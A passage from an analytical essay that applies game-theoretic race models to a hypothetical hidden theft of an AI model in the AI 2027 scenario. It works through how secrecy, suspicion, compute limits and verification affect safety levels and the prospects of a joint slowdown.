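4. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the safety level that the team chose. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

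The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much each team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare three levels of information. Either nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, or each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. They look for choices that no team would want to change, given what the others are doing. With two teams, the winner's safety level (which cannot go above 1) is then:

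- m / 2e if nobody knows anything;
- c / (1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability, where c is the winner's;
- gap / e if everyone knows everything, where the gap is the difference between the two capabilities.

The table gives the average chance of disaster in two cases, worked out from these formulas.

| Case | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
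| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High enmity (e = 1, m = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5, m = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

"Racing to the Precipice" concludes, surprisingly, that information about the teams' capabilities raises the danger. Teams that don't know where they stand have no particular reason to take risks. A team that learns it is weak will cut corners to stay in the race, and a team that learns its lead is narrow has to cut corners to protect it.

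A later paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revises this conclusion. They find that whether more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous depends on the conditions of the race. The second row of the table suggests why. When enmity is moderate, letting each team see its rival's capability as well as its own lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. A leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful, but without that information it has to allow for a close race.

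Neither model fits a hidden theft well. In both, teams have the same kind of information, and any uncertainty they have covers the right range of possibilities. After a hidden theft, DeepCent knows roughly how good both projects are, while OpenBrain is confident but wrong. The models also fix each team's capability at the start, so they can't represent one team stealing another's.

We can extend the first model to cover this case. Let e be 1, and let a gap of 0.6 stand for six months and 0.2 for two. Suppose OpenBrain always chooses the safety level that would be right for the gap it believes exists.

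- With no theft, the gap is 0.6, so OpenBrain chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins. The chance of disaster is 40%.
- With a theft that OpenBrain knows about, the gap is 0.2, so OpenBrain lowers its safety level to 0.2 and wins. The chance of disaster is 80%.
- With a hidden theft, OpenBrain still chooses 0.6. DeepCent can now win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is about 60%.

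On these figures, a hidden theft is worse than no theft but better than one OpenBrain knows about. OpenBrain races to keep its narrow lead if it knows about the theft, but otherwise goes slowly enough for the thief to win without taking every shortcut.

The result depends heavily on DeepCent knowing how careful OpenBrain is being. If DeepCent can't tell, it may cut its own safety to 0.1 to be sure of winning, which would raise the chance of disaster to 90%. The result also depends on OpenBrain wanting to be careful. Most Americans would care a lot about whether China won.

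Ignorance of a theft could calm the race somewhat. In *AI 2027* the theft adds to the sense of an arms race in Washington, and a President who had never heard of it would feel less pressure. But only the Americans would be calmer, and their calm would end abruptly if they later learned of the theft, perhaps when they had already used up much of their real lead.

### Suspicion without a theft

If the Americans think China might have copied their best model undetected, that worry could affect their behaviour even if China had taken nothing.

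Suppose OpenBrain is six months ahead of DeepCent if there was no theft and two months ahead if there was. It is willing to pause for as long as the chance of DeepCent overtaking it stays at or below 10%. It can then pause for up to six months if its analysts put the chance of a hidden theft at 9%, but for only two months if they put it at 11%, the same as if the theft were certain. A real government would not have such a sharp cut-off, but any government that cares mostly about the worst plausible case would behave somewhat like this.

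Such a small suspicion is hard to get rid of. If 30% of thefts never came to light, the security chief in the earlier example still put the chance of a theft at about 11% after six months with no sign of one, which is just enough to rule out the longer pause. Better detection would therefore help OpenBrain even if nobody ever tried to steal from it, because a developer that would almost certainly have noticed a theft can trust its lead.

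The worry can also reinforce itself. In an online debate about model security, one commenter imagines two countries that are equally strong but can't measure each other. Each thinks there is a 30% chance the other is well ahead, so each invests more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing more and increases its own investment again. Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union had built more long-range missiles than the United States. The United States was ahead but still built many more.

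Fear of secret theft would also make a joint slowdown harder to agree on. In the newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes a theoretical paper on whether competing firms stop before they cause a catastrophe. When firms trust one another very little, "every equilibrium races to ruin". At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

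In that paper, trust seems to mean a belief that the other firm is rational, so the result does not apply directly to a fear of theft. But a government that thought its rival was secretly running a stolen model would have trouble believing the rival's promise to stop. Clark concludes that slowing down will require companies to share information about their progress, and will require tools to verify that information.

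Suspecting a theft speeds up the race only if the leader thinks going faster would help. An American government that suspected a hidden theft could instead look harder for evidence and improve OpenBrain's security, which would be useful even if the suspicion was wrong. Both have smaller downsides than giving up safety work, and a government that did them early would have less to worry about later. The danger is greatest when suspicion arises late, for example in October, when there is only time to decide whether to pause.

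### How far the thief's chips limit the damage

A thief still needs computers to run a stolen model. In August 2027, DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while American companies together have 70%. DeepCent's chips are also lower in quality on average, and mixing several kinds makes them awkward to use together, although Agent-2 fixes much of that within about a month.

Another participant in the same online debate works through an example. A leading project has an AI that can do 90% of AI research. At full speed, the project needs four months to train a much better AI and another four to train something close to superintelligence. A rival has a copy of the first AI but only a fifth of the computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. The leader can't be sure of the rival's progress and thinks the rival might finish in as little as five months. The leader needs eight months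 at full speed, so it does not dare to pause.

The participant estimates that the rival would need at least 12 months to build something similar if it had no copy. The leader would then have at least 17 months, and could spend nine of them on safety and still finish first.

In the participant's example, the leader knows about the theft. If it didn't, it would act as if it had 17 months. In the worst case that would be a serious mistake, because the rival could finish in five. But with a fifth of the leader's computing power, the rival would most likely need about 40 months for its two steps. The leader would then have more time than it assumed, so a hidden theft would be much less dangerous to it.

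DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power, not a fifth. By the same reasoning its two steps would take 16 months against OpenBrain's eight, so OpenBrain could still spend up to eight months on safety and finish level. (The calculation assumes that halving the chips doubles the time. If AI researchers find ways to train models much more cheaply, as another participant expects, having fewer chips will matter less.)

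The White House could widen the gap by carrying out its plan to give OpenBrain other American companies' data centres, which would leave OpenBrain with five times DeepCent's computing power. This would do the most to make a stolen Agent-2 harmless, but officials who did not know about the theft would see no need for it.

These calculations also assume that both countries are racing to build the most capable AI, which may not be true of China. Lohn argues that American companies compete to build the most capable AI whatever it costs, while China wants its AI to be widely used, and its companies give away cheap models that are good enough for many purposes. A state with that aim would gain less from a stolen model it had to hide, because it could not use that model to win customers. Lohn also thinks that some Chinese motives for theft are getting stronger, because the leading models now give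 an advantage in hacking. In *AI 2027*, China changes its aim in mid-2026, when its leaders commit to catching up.

### Access on both sides

Some people think a race would be steadier if neither side could keep its models to itself. The commenter who imagined two equally strong countries argues that a race gets worse when one side fears that the other has a decisive model but can't steal it to find out. On this view, it would be best if the major powers could all access one another's models. Companies would also have less reason to rush if rivals could catch up almost immediately.

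Lohn's testimony supports one part of this. Outsiders could not then try Anthropic's Mythos, and he says that if China wants to know what it can do, "they have to steal it". A thief would have less need to guess at the model's abilities, and might find it less frightening than the rumours.

Other participants in the debate raised some good objections:

- Knowing how many nuclear weapons a rival has does not give you any. Taking its AI does give you the AI, and you can use it to build a better one faster.
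- The leader will eventually secure its models. A theft just before then removes much of its lead and leaves it racing to stay ahead, with less room to negotiate.
- Each side could let the other use its models over the internet without handing over the weights. The difficulty is proving that the model on offer is really the best one and that nobody has weakened it.

A hidden theft has few of the benefits that the commenter hopes for, because only China learns anything from it. China might be a little calmer, but the Americans would be as worried or complacent as before. If American spies also got a proper look inside DeepCent, they would find Agent-2 there, so the theft couldn't stay hidden for long once both sides had access.

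The *AI 2027* team now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent and by spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Openness by agreement would give rivals some of the reassurance they could get from theft.

Any such agreement would need checks. According to Fortune (2026), experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, and the leading laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules. Governments would also need to verify each other's compliance with shared rules, but a hidden theft would complicate this in a way that neither side could discuss openly.

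In *AI 2027* China wants a treaty in August and is desperate for one by November. If the theft were still a secret, American inspectors who examined the models in DeepCent's data centres would probably recognise the stolen Agent-2, though inspectors who only counted chips and measured electricity use might find nothing. China could admit the theft before the talks began, or insist on the weaker kind of inspection. It could also try to remove every trace of Agent-2, but that would be hard because DeepCent has spent months training the model further and using it in its research. If China refused thorough inspections to protect its secret, the Americans would probably misread the refusal as a sign that it did not mean to keep its promise to stop, and both projects would carry on.
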